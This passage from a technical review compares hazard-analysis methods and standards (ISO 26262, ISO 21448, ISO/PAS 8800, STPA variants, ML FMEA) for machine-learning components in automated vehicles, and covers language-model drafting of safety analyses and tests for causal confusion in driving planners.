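A defender of the existing standards could say that ISO 21448, with its focus on insufficient performance, already covers learned flaws.

Abbaspour and colleagues' main case supports this defence. Their system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways and similar roads, and drivers must still supervise it (Level 2 automation). In the hazardous scenario, the car is on a road close to a motorway, but the system wrongly locates it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and a wrongly computed path takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle or an object.

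Under ISO 26262, the analysis rated unintended activation as class 2 for severity, exposure and controllability. These add up to 6, which means ordinary quality management and no ASIL. The analysis described the safety goal as not safety relevant because the driver must make sure the road is suitable. On roads that drivers use almost every day, the exposure class would be 4 and the same event would be ASIL B.

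They then assessed the feature under ISO 21448 and again rated severity and controllability as class 2. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with both ratings above zero, however rare the situation is, so the developers now had to deal with the hazard that had dropped out of the first analysis.

Next, Abbaspour and colleagues drew a cause tree, which works backwards from the collision, and showed how a hidden learning problem could contribute to it. So an analyst can identify a possible internal hazard with a conventional method. But "learning problem" is a category of cause, and they did not examine a trained model to find out whether it had such a problem. Their first remedy was to require several different sensing procedures to confirm that the car is on a permitted road. This could prevent the collision even if the flaw stayed in the network.

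ISO 21448 is therefore a strong counterargument to the claim that conventional analysis overlooks the danger. It is a weaker answer to the objection that such analysis fails to identify causes, because engineers can reduce risk as the standard requires by adding a sensor or restricting where the car may drive, without learning what is wrong with the network.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the newest of the three documents and goes further into the model. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles but leaves hazard and risk analysis to those standards, because that analysis belongs at the level of the whole vehicle. Its own safety analysis starts once the vehicle-level work has produced safety requirements for the AI system.

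According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the aim of this safety analysis is to detect faults and AI errors that could violate the safety requirements, analyse their causes, and work out measures against them. These measures can include changes to the model's design, the training data or the requirements themselves.

Datasets have a separate safety analysis. Developers look for shortcomings in the data that could affect safety, and they link every safety requirement for the AI system to requirements for the data, so that the connection can be traced in both directions. For example, if the car must recognise pedestrians at dusk, a requirement for enough dusk scenes in the data should trace back to that safety requirement. ISO also provides a causal model for tracing the sources of an AI system's insufficiencies, and an annex with an example of STPA.

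The third premise does not apply to a company that follows the document, because the company must analyze more than the operating phase. The company must also identify the causes of AI errors, which answers part of the fourth premise.

The ISO document gives less help with finding causes inside a network. Abbaspour and colleagues list suitable techniques for the safety analysis: fault trees, FMEA, STPA, event trees, Bayesian networks and HAZOP. Nearly all of these are open to the criticisms in the four premises. An engineer can use a fault tree to organise suspicions about a network, but has to test them some other way. ISO also notes that the document does not focus on the details of specific AI methods, such as deep neural networks.

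The document is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. ISO published it in December 2024 and marked it "to be revised" in February 2026. The first edition remains available.

### Containing a hazard from outside

The most practical objection to the argument is that engineers may not need to know why a network fails if they add an independent limiter that works. The limiter is a simple system that checks the planner's commands and overrides any that would take the vehicle past a safety limit.

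Stopping for an obstacle is a case where this works well. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction delay t and braking at rate b, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², this comes to about 16 metres. A limiter with its own radar can brake when a stationary obstacle is only slightly farther away than that. It does not matter whether the planner missed the obstacle, misjudged its distance or learned to ignore it. To design this limiter, engineers need a list of vehicle-level hazards, which conventional analysis provides.

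The limiter has to measure the hazard, though. If a planner ignores red lights, a radar that detects obstacles will not stop the car from entering an empty junction. A limiter for red lights needs to recognise traffic lights, which probably means adding another neural network with flaws of its own. Unnecessary braking is hard to limit for a similar reason. The limiter could cap how hard the car brakes, but the cap would also apply in a real emergency unless the limiter could recognise one.

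The limiter also has to be independent. If F is a dangerous failure of the planner and M is a failure of the limiter to step in, the probability of both is

P(F and M) = P(F) × P(M given F).

Suppose the planner fails dangerously in one situation in 10,000, and the limiter fails in one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in one situation in ten million. But if the two systems share a camera and low sun causes most of the planner's failures, the limiter might fail in half of the situations where the planner does. Both would then fail in one situation in 20,000, which is 500 times as often.

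Kou and colleagues' design for a highway driving system shows how easily monitors can lose their independence from the modules they check. The design adds monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path. Depending on the risk, the system can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, escalate to another function or shut down. But the monitors exchange information with the data processing, perception and planning modules they check. If the perception module misses a vehicle and the path monitor has no other source of data, both will register the path as clear.

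Kou and colleagues also list ways such safeguards could be unsafe. The check on planned paths might miss a conflict in dense traffic, or developers might set the safety thresholds too leniently. A command to avoid a collision might also come too late. Once the car is within its stopping distance of an obstacle, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. Developers can avoid this by making the limiter intervene earlier, but it will then brake unnecessarily more often. Uber faced this trade-off before the Tempe crash, when it chose to delay emergency braking because of false alarms.

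Some safeguards check the network's input instead of its commands. Arshadizadeh and colleagues built one for a simulated convoy in which a network reads traffic signs. Their monitor compares each camera image with the training images using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to shift to match another. It calculates a p-value for each of the three colour channels. If the lowest is 0.01 or less, the monitor treats the sign reading as unreliable, and the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

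A monitor like this is useful when a flaw appears only in unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy fog, but much less useful when the triggering scene looks ordinary. An image of a red light with no car in front of it may have nearly the same mix of colours as thousands of training images, so the monitor would accept it and the planner would still make its mistake. It is also risky to rely on a network's own confidence score, because a network that has learned the wrong cue can be confident when it is wrong. One of Abbaspour and colleagues' requirements relies on such a score. In their example, the car requests a safe state when confidence falls below 0.80.

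Their numbers also show how much a company may expect its safeguards to do. Their requirement allows one false classification in ten hours, or about one per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. Their example of a safety target is at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. If the classifier only just met its requirement, the rest of the system and the driver would have to prevent harm in at least 999 of every 1,000 errors.

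Not every internal hazard is an emergency, because a limiter can contain some of them. For obstacles ahead of the car, a well-designed limiter may reduce the risk more quickly and reliably than searching for the flaw in the model. Engineers have more reason to look inside the model when the hazard depends on the meaning of a scene, or when the same cause could make both the planner and the limiter fail.

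### Comparing the methods

Even if conventional analysis misses internal hazards, newer methods may miss them too. DeepSTPA and UniSTPA, two extensions of STPA, cover a model's development and its inner parts, and each comes with a table ranking it above older methods.

Kou and colleagues rate fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and their own UniSTPA on nine characteristics. For the analysis of learning-based systems, they rate the first three as weak, STPA as moderate and UniSTPA as strong. UniSTPA gets or shares the best rating on everything except cost and time. They do not give criteria for the ratings or report that a separate group made them. They also state that traditional STPA would have missed most of the unsafe control actions they found, but they did not have a team apply traditional STPA to the same highway system.

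*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* compares DeepSTPA only with ordinary STPA, using emergency braking as the case. In its table, STPA identifies hazards and their causes "partially" and DeepSTPA does so "comprehensively", but DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. The paper calls the difference in coverage unsurprising, because DeepSTPA includes more control actions and an analyst can therefore derive more unsafe ones. This fairly describes DeepSTPA's scope, but a longer list of possible causes may include many that are not present in any real model.

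The cost of ordinary STPA is "low" in the DeepSTPA table and "high" in Kou and colleagues' table. Both ratings may be reasonable, since each is relative to different alternatives, but this also means that a reader cannot combine them.

Sun and colleagues had less at stake in their comparison of HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and FRAM because all four methods already existed. FRAM looks at how normal variations in a system's functions can add up to an accident. Sun and colleagues applied the four methods to emergency braking and evaluated them with a theory of why people accept and use new technology. They discuss each method's advantages and the possibility of combining them. The DeepSTPA comparison takes its STPA baseline from this study, along with a list of attributes shortened to suit its own purpose.

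Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards in their collision avoidance system with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Both methods found 13 of the same hazards, which makes 30 different hazards in total. The team concluded that the results were similar, although theory would suggest a clear advantage for STPA on a system with so much software.

| Comparison | Methods | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | Fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP, STPA, UniSTPA | Their own ratings | UniSTPA best overall |
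| *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* | STPA, DeepSTPA | Its own ratings, after a case study | DeepSTPA more comprehensive but more costly |
| Sun and colleagues | HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, STPA | A theory of technology acceptance | Advantages of each, and possible combinations |
| Sulaman and colleagues | FMEA, STPA | Hazards found in the same system | Similar results, with 13 of 30 hazards in common |

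The independent comparisons also have limits. Engineers may accept a method because it is easy to use, even if it misses learned flaws. Sulaman and colleagues studied a single system and compared FMEA with ordinary STPA, so we cannot infer from their result how well DeepSTPA or UniSTPA would do. Their result is still a reason to be cautious about ratings based on what a method should be able to find, particularly since each method found hazards that the other missed.

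A better test would use a planner with a known flaw, such as one that developers had trained to stop for cars but ignore red lights. Separate teams would analyse it with different methods. Each team would have the same amount of time and would not be told about the flaw. The organisers could then count how many teams named the flaw, and how many flaws they reported that the planner did not have.

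## Hazard analysis extended into the model and its development

In ordinary STPA, an analyst draws a learned planner as a single box and considers which of its commands could be dangerous. DeepSTPA and UniSTPA add the planner's internal parts and the developers who built it to the diagram. With RL-STPA, the analyst experiments on the planner without looking inside it.

### DeepSTPA and an emergency brake

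*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* introduces DeepSTPA, which keeps the five steps of STPA but greatly enlarges the control diagram. The diagram shows the development stages of data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment across the page. Developers are controllers, and their decisions are control actions that affect the next stage. Down the page, the analyst splits the model into layers (the successive steps of calculation between input and output) and gives each layer a function.

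The driving example is an emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network, which is trained by reinforcement learning. In each state s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the expected total future reward from taking action a now, for every available action. The system then chooses the action with the highest estimate. Training uses a simulator, so the developers prepare an environment instead of a dataset. They write the reward function, choose the simulated scenes, design the network, and decide how often the system tries actions other than the one with the highest estimate. They also set up a replay buffer, which stores past experience for the network to learn from.

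The analyst checks each arrow in the diagram for unsafe control actions. The paper gives five examples:

- The developers write an incomplete reward function.
- They choose the wrong hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.
- The braking component does not give the correct signal.
- A convolutional layer has too large a window or stride, so it extracts too little information.
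- The network's highest estimated Q-value differs from the true maximum.

Ordinary STPA would find the incorrect braking signal. The other four come from the added parts of the diagram.

An incomplete reward function leaves out a secondary goal. For example, a developer might give a reward of −100 for a collision and zero for everything else, in a simulator with no traffic behind the car. A car that stops at once and never moves again would get a total reward of zero, the highest possible, so training would not favor normal driving over stopping. On a real road, the car would brake for no reason and another vehicle could run into it. An engineer can find this gap by reading the reward function, without examining the network.

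The stride problem is inside the network. A convolutional layer moves a small window across the image and calculates values at each stop. The stride is the number of pixels the window moves each time. With a window three pixels wide and a stride of eight, the layer reads three columns of pixels and skips the next five. In two dimensions it reads 9 of every 64 pixels, or about 14%. If this is the first layer, later layers cannot recover what it skipped, and a distant pedestrian's leg four pixels wide could fall entirely in a gap. The paper makes the same criticism of large windows, but this is more doubtful because a larger window takes in more of the surroundings.

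Calling a stride an "unsafe control action" uses the term loosely. A stride is a design choice, and in the handbook's terms it would be a possible cause of the incorrect braking signal.

The paper suggests four causes for the error in the Q-values: poor generalisation, a poor balance between trying new actions and using familiar ones, a need for too many training samples, and rewards that come too rarely. Its remedies are altered copies of training data, occasional random actions, experience replay and extra intermediate rewards. This is standard advice for almost any deep Q-network, and the control diagram already includes the replay buffer. The reward and stride examples are more useful because an engineer can check them against a particular design.

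### UniSTPA and a highway system

Kou and colleagues apply UniSTPA to their modular highway system in five stages. First, during information gathering, the team designs the roads, traffic and weather for training. Data preparation then combines sensor readings with maps and the vehicle's own motion. During closed-loop training, the perception, navigation, and prediction and planning modules learn together, while a world model simulates how the surroundings respond to the car. In verification, an evaluator scores the planned paths and a validator rejects unsafe ones. The last stage is deployment in a production vehicle.

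They list 14 representative unsafe control actions:

| Stage | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Leaving out weaving traffic at ramps; leaving out the sharp changes of light at tunnel entrances and exits |
| Data preparation | Collecting too little data in bad weather at high speed; omitting temporary speed limits at roadworks; failing to resolve conflicts between sensors |
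| Closed-loop training | Training perception that misses small obstacles; training navigation that misreads instructions at complex interchanges; training poor prediction of lane changes; favouring fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | Missing conflicts between paths in dense traffic; scoring emergency manoeuvres too highly |
| Deployment | Setting safety thresholds too leniently; carrying out emergency avoidance too late; not asking the driver to take over when the car leaves its permitted conditions |

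Only the deployment stage resembles the usual STPA diagram. Kou and colleagues work out causes for six of the 14 actions, which gives 20 causal scenarios and 17 safety requirements.

One of the six concerns debris or lost cargo on the road. The unsafe control action is to train a perception module that detects small obstacles poorly. It can lead to two of the vehicle-level hazards, failing to keep the correct lane position and failing to keep a safe distance. Kou and colleagues suggest three causes and derive a requirement from each, although the first two share one:

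| Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| The training data contains too few small obstacles | Build a dedicated dataset of small obstacles on high-speed roads |
| The labels for small obstacles are poor | Set annotation standards for that dataset |
| The network is bad at extracting the features of small moving targets | Change the architecture so that it extracts features at several scales |

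At 120 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 79 metres to stop. At that distance, an object 20 cm wide covers only about four pixels in a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. If the network's early layers shrink the image eightfold, the object is half a cell wide. A network that extracts features at several scales also uses finer versions of the image, in which the object is still visible.

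Putting the data and the labels in one requirement makes sense. If annotators leave small debris unmarked, training treats it as empty road, and more images with the same labels would teach the network to ignore debris more consistently. But the requirements do not specify how small an object the car must detect, from how far away, or how reliably. A tester would need those numbers to decide whether the developers had met the requirements.

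A model may predict lane changes poorly because its training data contains too few complex lane changes, because it is too simple to pick up early signs of one, or because information passes too slowly between modules. The loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce, may also give lane-change prediction too little weight. The corresponding requirements are more varied data, an attention mechanism that covers several moments in time, faster sharing of information between modules, and a new loss function.

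Some requirements could add new internal hazards. For example, Kou and colleagues propose improving verification by using reinforcement learning to assess the risk of planned paths. That assessor would be another trained model and would need its own hazard analysis.

Once the car is on the road, the system's three monitors trigger graded responses, from a takeover request to shutdown. They also send information back to the developers, who can turn a problem with a path into a new test scene, change the network or its training in response to a perception defect, or recalibrate the sensors when motion data is odd. This feedback could show which suspected causes matter in practice, but only for problems the monitors detect. If both the perception module and the perception monitor miss a piece of debris, the developers get no report of it.

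### RL-STPA and a drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues train the network on the whole task, then test it separately on each phase, rather than trying to break the network into parts. Analysts can find the phases by dividing the mission in time, by grouping situations in which the network has similar internal activity, or by asking experts. For a car, the phases might be joining a motorway, changing lanes and leaving at an exit.

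The analyst then lists unsafe actions for each phase and looks for them by changing the conditions. The proposed changes cover three areas:

- **Sensors:** random noise, blocking up to half the field of view, and delays of up to five frames.
- **Actuators:** random noise and a lag of up to five time steps.
- **Environment:** wind of up to 40 mph (18 m/s), fog and moving obstacles.

With five settings for each of these eight quantities, testing every combination once would require 390,625 tests (5⁸). Senczyszyn and colleagues propose sampling the more important regions, but their published results cover only wind and the arrangement of obstacles.

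These results are for their simulated delivery drone, not a car. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The team divided the drone's mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. In that test, the drone started on one side of an obstacle and had to reach a target on the other.

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
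| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With no wind and three trees instead of one, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the drone steering too weakly or too strongly to avoid obstacles. It steered too weakly with three trees, but erred in both directions in a 9 m/s wind.

Even in still air, the drone created a hazard that neither the success rate nor a crash count would show. All 20 flights past a single tree reached the target, but the drone still came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which the team had listed as a hazard.

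Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This conclusion seems generous, given the breaches of the minimum distance and the 5% failure rate at the upper limit. The samples are also small, and a drone that fails on 14% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row.

They then used the results to change the training, adding a stage of three million time steps for each wind level and a reward penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not reported how the retrained drone performed, so their explanation that the original training included too little disturbance is plausible but untested.

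Unlike the DeepSTPA and UniSTPA case studies, this one measured how a trained model behaves. It did not identify what in the network caused that behavior, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of causes. Testing can also miss failures that the chosen disturbances don't trigger. For example, a car's planner that stops at red lights only when there is another car ahead could pass every test with noise, delay and fog, because none of these removes the car ahead.

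### HAZOP and FMEA for machine learning

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP, an older hazard analysis method, and applies it at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. Several of the researchers later worked on DeepSTPA.

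The method needs new guide words because a deviation such as "too much flow" means little for a dataset. "Less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and Qi and colleagues add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). As in ordinary HAZOP, the analyst applies these words to each part of the system. Applying "wrong" to a label, for example, gives a wrong label, which could lower the detector's accuracy. The cause may be a person's labelling mistake, which a check of the labels could catch. Inside the model, applying "wrong" to feature extraction gives a layer that loses part of the image, perhaps because of a badly chosen setting.

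They call problems in development or inside the model "latent hazards" because these cannot cause an accident until they affect the rest of the system. The term is close to "internal hazard" but also covers problems that exist only in the data. Analysts examine each layer separately in models of up to five layers, and group layers into blocks in larger models. Analysts can skip the inner level if they have already found and mitigated every hazard at the higher levels.

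Connecting the levels is harder. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at different levels, so that "no localisation" in the model might explain "no action" by the vehicle. They concede that this works only if experts happen to choose matching words. They also sketch a Bayesian network that would link causes by probability, but its numbers are only illustrative.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that learned components have their own types of fault, such as a flawed training set or network structure, but that these all produce the same failure, an incorrect output for some input. An FMEA of the finished network would therefore have few failure modes to list.

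In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland analyse the development process. They adapt process failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which manufacturers use to find out how each step on a production line could go wrong. They divide machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying feedback from the deployed model. Each step has possible failures, causes and remedies, and the team uses the usual FMEA ratings to decide what to fix first.

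Some entries are directly useful for driving models. If data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season. If the test data derives from the training data, good results can give false confidence. Others are less convincing. The suggested remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to optimise the hyperparameters, which would only tune the wrong algorithm. Schmitt and colleagues also left it to future work to show that the method brings benefits.

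The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds an opening step to define the problem and analyse system-level hazards, and a later step to construct the correct answers or reward signals for training. Poor debris labels and an incomplete braking reward would both belong in the later step. The paper also provides rating scales written for machine learning and applies the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

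Two other adaptations start from the weaknesses of perception networks. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses an FMEA-like table for pedestrian recognition to link types of error to insufficiencies in the model, their causes and countermeasures. It also recommends working backwards from failures found during validation, which has the advantage of starting with an error the model has actually made.

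*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) derives safety goals from general limitations of deep neural networks. For example, poor generalisation could make a car miss an object in unfamiliar conditions and cause a fatal collision, so the corresponding goal is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. The goal is sensible, but a tester cannot check whether a model meets it without knowing which scenarios to include and how reliable detection must be.

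### Language models that draft the analysis

All of these methods take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using large language models to write the first draft. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on risk assessment under ISO 26262. Its benchmark contains 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all involving a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models had to describe the hazardous event and who was at risk, then rate severity, exposure and controllability.

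The models usually identified the right people at risk but did badly on the ratings. The ratings determine a level (an ASIL or QM), and the best macro-F1 score for that level was 0.261 out of 1. F1 combines how often a model is right when it assigns a level with the share of that level's cases it finds, and the macro average weights rare and common levels equally. A simple rule-based program scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

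Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Of the cases engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C, the models mislabelled 14.9% as QM without written reasoning and 41.0% with it. Overall accuracy can hide this because QM is so common in the data. Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% with written reasoning.

One of the two recurring errors Wu and colleagues found was misjudging controllability. In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h with a vulnerable road user crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated controllability as class 1 because the driver had a realistic chance of avoiding the collision. The model chose class 3, which raised the result from ASIL B to ASIL D. This error adds cost but errs on the side of caution, unlike wrongly assigning a QM rating.

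The other error was leaving out important context. The engineers described a car accelerating on a downhill road into a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's description put the collision on a straight road and omitted the distance. Wu and colleagues say that the models often produce plausible hazard descriptions, but no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the engineers' chain of events. The comparison may be partly unfair, because the published summary of the downhill case gives the distance but does not mention a slope.

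SAFARI covers one powertrain malfunction, so it does not test whether language models can suggest flaws inside a driving network. The study tested GPT-5.5 and other models, and newer ones may do better.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that language-model tools for drafting STPA can cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and keep no record of how they produced a result. Their own tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks then flag vague words such as "adequate" and "timely".

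Even with this structure, the amount of output depended heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on emergency braking, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the longer lists include dangers that the shorter ones missed or divide the same dangers more finely.

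### Possible causes and actual flaws

DeepSTPA and UniSTPA produce lists of causes that an expert considers possible. Neither paper examined a trained model to see whether it had any of them. The braking case builds on an emergency brake that other researchers had already designed, but the paper does not test whether the stride in the brake's network loses important detail. Kou and colleagues say their highway analysis uncovered "specific internal model flaws", but these flaws are hypotheses, because the team did not count debris in a dataset, check any labels or measure how well a network detects small objects.

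A defender of these methods can reply that a list of hypotheses helps testers decide where to look. A driving model has too many weights and possible situations to search without some idea of what to search for. The debris example supports this reply because the three suspected causes call for different checks. A team can count the small obstacles in its training data with a database query and check the labels by having a second group relabel a sample of images. If the data and labels are both good and the car still misses debris, the architecture becomes a stronger suspect. Techniques for testing such causes exist, and they are easier to use when an analyst has named a specific cause, such as "the stride is too large", than when the hypothesis is only that "the model generalises poorly".

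The reply works only for causes that someone has listed. Most of Kou and colleagues' 20 causal scenarios describe something missing or inadequate, such as too little data, a network that is too simple or a monitor that is not sensitive enough. None describes a module that learns to rely on the wrong cue despite having plenty of data, like the planner that stops for the car ahead and ignores the red light.

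## Testing whether a planner relies on the wrong cues

Causal confusion occurs when a planner learns an association that held in its training data but does not explain why drivers act as they do. For example, the planner may stop for the car ahead but ignore the red light. An analyst can test for this by changing one thing the planner perceives, keeping the rest the same, and measuring how far the planned path moves.

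### An imitator that waits for the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by imitation. Network A receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recorded driving closely. On the road, network B brakes for pedestrians, but network A brakes only when the light is already on. Because the light comes on only after the car brakes, network A does not start braking by itself.

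The two networks are hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and video games. They gave some networks an extra input showing the expert's previous action, such as a small number in the corner of the game screen. In Pong, the networks with the number predicted the expert's moves better than the networks without it, but scored worse when they played.

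They also point to an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V, which compared a planner that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The planner with past positions predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the planners drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the results varied widely. Past positions contain useful information, but they also reveal what the driver was just doing, and a planner can usually predict well by repeating that.

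*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed these failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In covariate shift, a model's own actions lead it into situations that are missing from the recordings. Both explanations can be true, since network A's reliance on the light does harm only once network A is driving. Under either explanation, switching the light on in a familiar scene would show whether the network relies on it.

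### Observing a cue and setting it

Three variables are enough to show what goes wrong:

brake light ← hazard on the road → driver's braking

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a driver who brakes when a pedestrian steps out. Braking turns on a dashboard light. While the pedestrian is still there, the driver keeps braking and the light stays on. The pedestrian is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. The causal diagram has no arrow from the light to the driver's braking, because drivers do not brake in response to their own dashboard.

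Suppose there is a hazard in 10% of moments and the driver brakes in exactly those moments. The light comes on and goes off slightly late, so it is on in 90% of the moments with a hazard and 1% of the others. It is therefore on 9.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01). Someone who only watches would find

P(braking | light on) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91.

Now suppose an engineer connects the light to a switch and turns it on at random. Researchers write this as do(light on), and the probability of braking becomes an average over how common hazards are:

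P(braking | do(light on)) = Σ_h P(braking | light on, h) × P(h) = 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.10.

The driver still brakes in 10% of moments, because switching the light doesn't change the hazards. Network A would brake whenever the engineer turned the light on, because it uses the light to decide when to brake, which the driver never did. In ordinary recordings, both brake when the light is on, so the engineer can tell them apart only by setting the light.

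### A false cue that always holds

Analysts can find a false cue by studying the training data, without experimenting on the planner, if the cue sometimes appears without the behavior it usually accompanies. For example, if drivers brake near a certain billboard only on sunny days, an analyst can compare sunny and rainy recordings and see that drivers don't always brake near it.

If a cue holds throughout the recordings, no statistic of them can show whether the drivers were responding to that cue or to something else. For example, suppose another car has stopped ahead in every recording of a red light. Planner A, which stops for red lights and stopped cars, and planner B, which stops only for stopped cars, then both fit the recordings exactly. More recordings of the same kind would not help, nor would splitting them by weather, road type or time of day.

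A shortcut can sometimes solve the training problem perfectly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes part of a learned controller that can reproduce its target exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

To tell the cue from the cause, an analyst needs information from outside the data, such as a new recording in which one appears without the other, an experiment, or knowledge of how the world works.

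### How CADET scores an object

*CADET* (2026), by Guo, Chen and colleagues at the car maker Geely, uses physics as the outside knowledge. It compares how much an object affects the plan with whether the object could physically matter to the car. Unlike remedies such as CausalVAD, the method tests a finished planner without retraining it. It suits planners that keep an internal list of perceived objects, each with a position, speed, class and detection confidence.

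The first quantity is the object's influence. The analyst removes object i from the list, runs the planner again and measures the distance r_i between the old and new paths. Dividing by the largest such distance in the scene gives a number between 0 and 1:

I_i = r_i / max_j r_j

The second quantity is the object's plausibility:

ρ_i = c_i × max(π_i, τ_i) × ω_i

Here c_i is the detection confidence, and π_i is the overlap between the object's expected position and the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency τ_i rises towards 1 as the time to collision gets shorter, and ω_i is a class weight that is higher for vulnerable road users. A parked van well off the road has a plausibility near zero, however often its presence coincided with braking in the training data.

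The score combines the two:

score_i = I_i × (1 − ρ_i) × (1 + λσ_i)

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain (σ_i measures the variation and λ sets its weight). In a test of single frames, this factor is 1. Any object with a plausibility of 0.6 or more automatically gets a score of zero. CADET flags objects that score above 0.5.

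For example, a roadside mailbox with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.05 scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so CADET flags it. A car directly ahead with an influence of 1.0 and a plausibility of 0.85 would score 0.15 by the formula alone, but the hard rule sets its score to zero. A tree with an influence of 0.01 scores at most 0.01, because the planner hardly reacts to it.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, influence is relative to the other objects in the scene, so the most influential object gets 1.0 even if removing it moves the path by only a few centimetres. Second, plausibility depends on the planner's perception. If the planner detects a pedestrian in its path with a confidence of only 0.3, and the class weight is 1, the pedestrian's plausibility cannot exceed 0.3. With an influence of 1.0, the pedestrian would score at least 0.7, and CADET would flag a real danger as a false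 cue.

### Results on artificial scenes and on SparseDrive

Recordings of real driving do not come with labels for false cues, so Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two deliberate flaws. The planner brakes for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The scenes also contain vehicles and pedestrians that the planner should brake for, and trees that it ignores. Guo and colleagues compared four ways of flagging the false cues:

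| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| High influence, in a class whose influence varies with the weather | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET's score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Using high influence alone also flags the vehicles that the planner is right to brake for, and using low plausibility alone flags every tree. The weather comparison finds the billboards but misses the mailboxes, as expected from the argument about cues that always hold.

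CADET's F1 of 0.92 shows that it works well on the type of flaw it targets. Guo and colleagues chose roadside objects as the false cues, which the plausibility formula identifies well. The result doesn't show how many of a real planner's flaws are of this type.

They then tested SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 frames of real driving with 4,016 detected objects. Removing an object that could physically matter changed the planned path about 9.5 times as much, on average, as removing one that could not (0.046 versus 0.005 on a relative measure). SparseDrive therefore mostly responds to the right objects.

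The most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average. Guo and colleagues conclude that in some frames the planner relies on an irrelevant object as heavily as on a relevant one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because each frame has about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen values will usually be far above the typical one. Removing an object also gives the network an input unlike those it trained on, which could change the path for reasons unrelated to the object's meaning.

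When Guo and colleagues hid the flagged objects from SparseDrive, its average distance from the recorded path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. They take the shift of less than 0.1 metres as evidence that these standard open-loop metrics do not show what a planner relies on. But both metrics got slightly worse, so the experiment gives no evidence that the planner drives better without the flagged objects. Guo and colleagues leave closed-loop tests, in which the planner would control the car, to future work.

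### Why the obvious stability test fails

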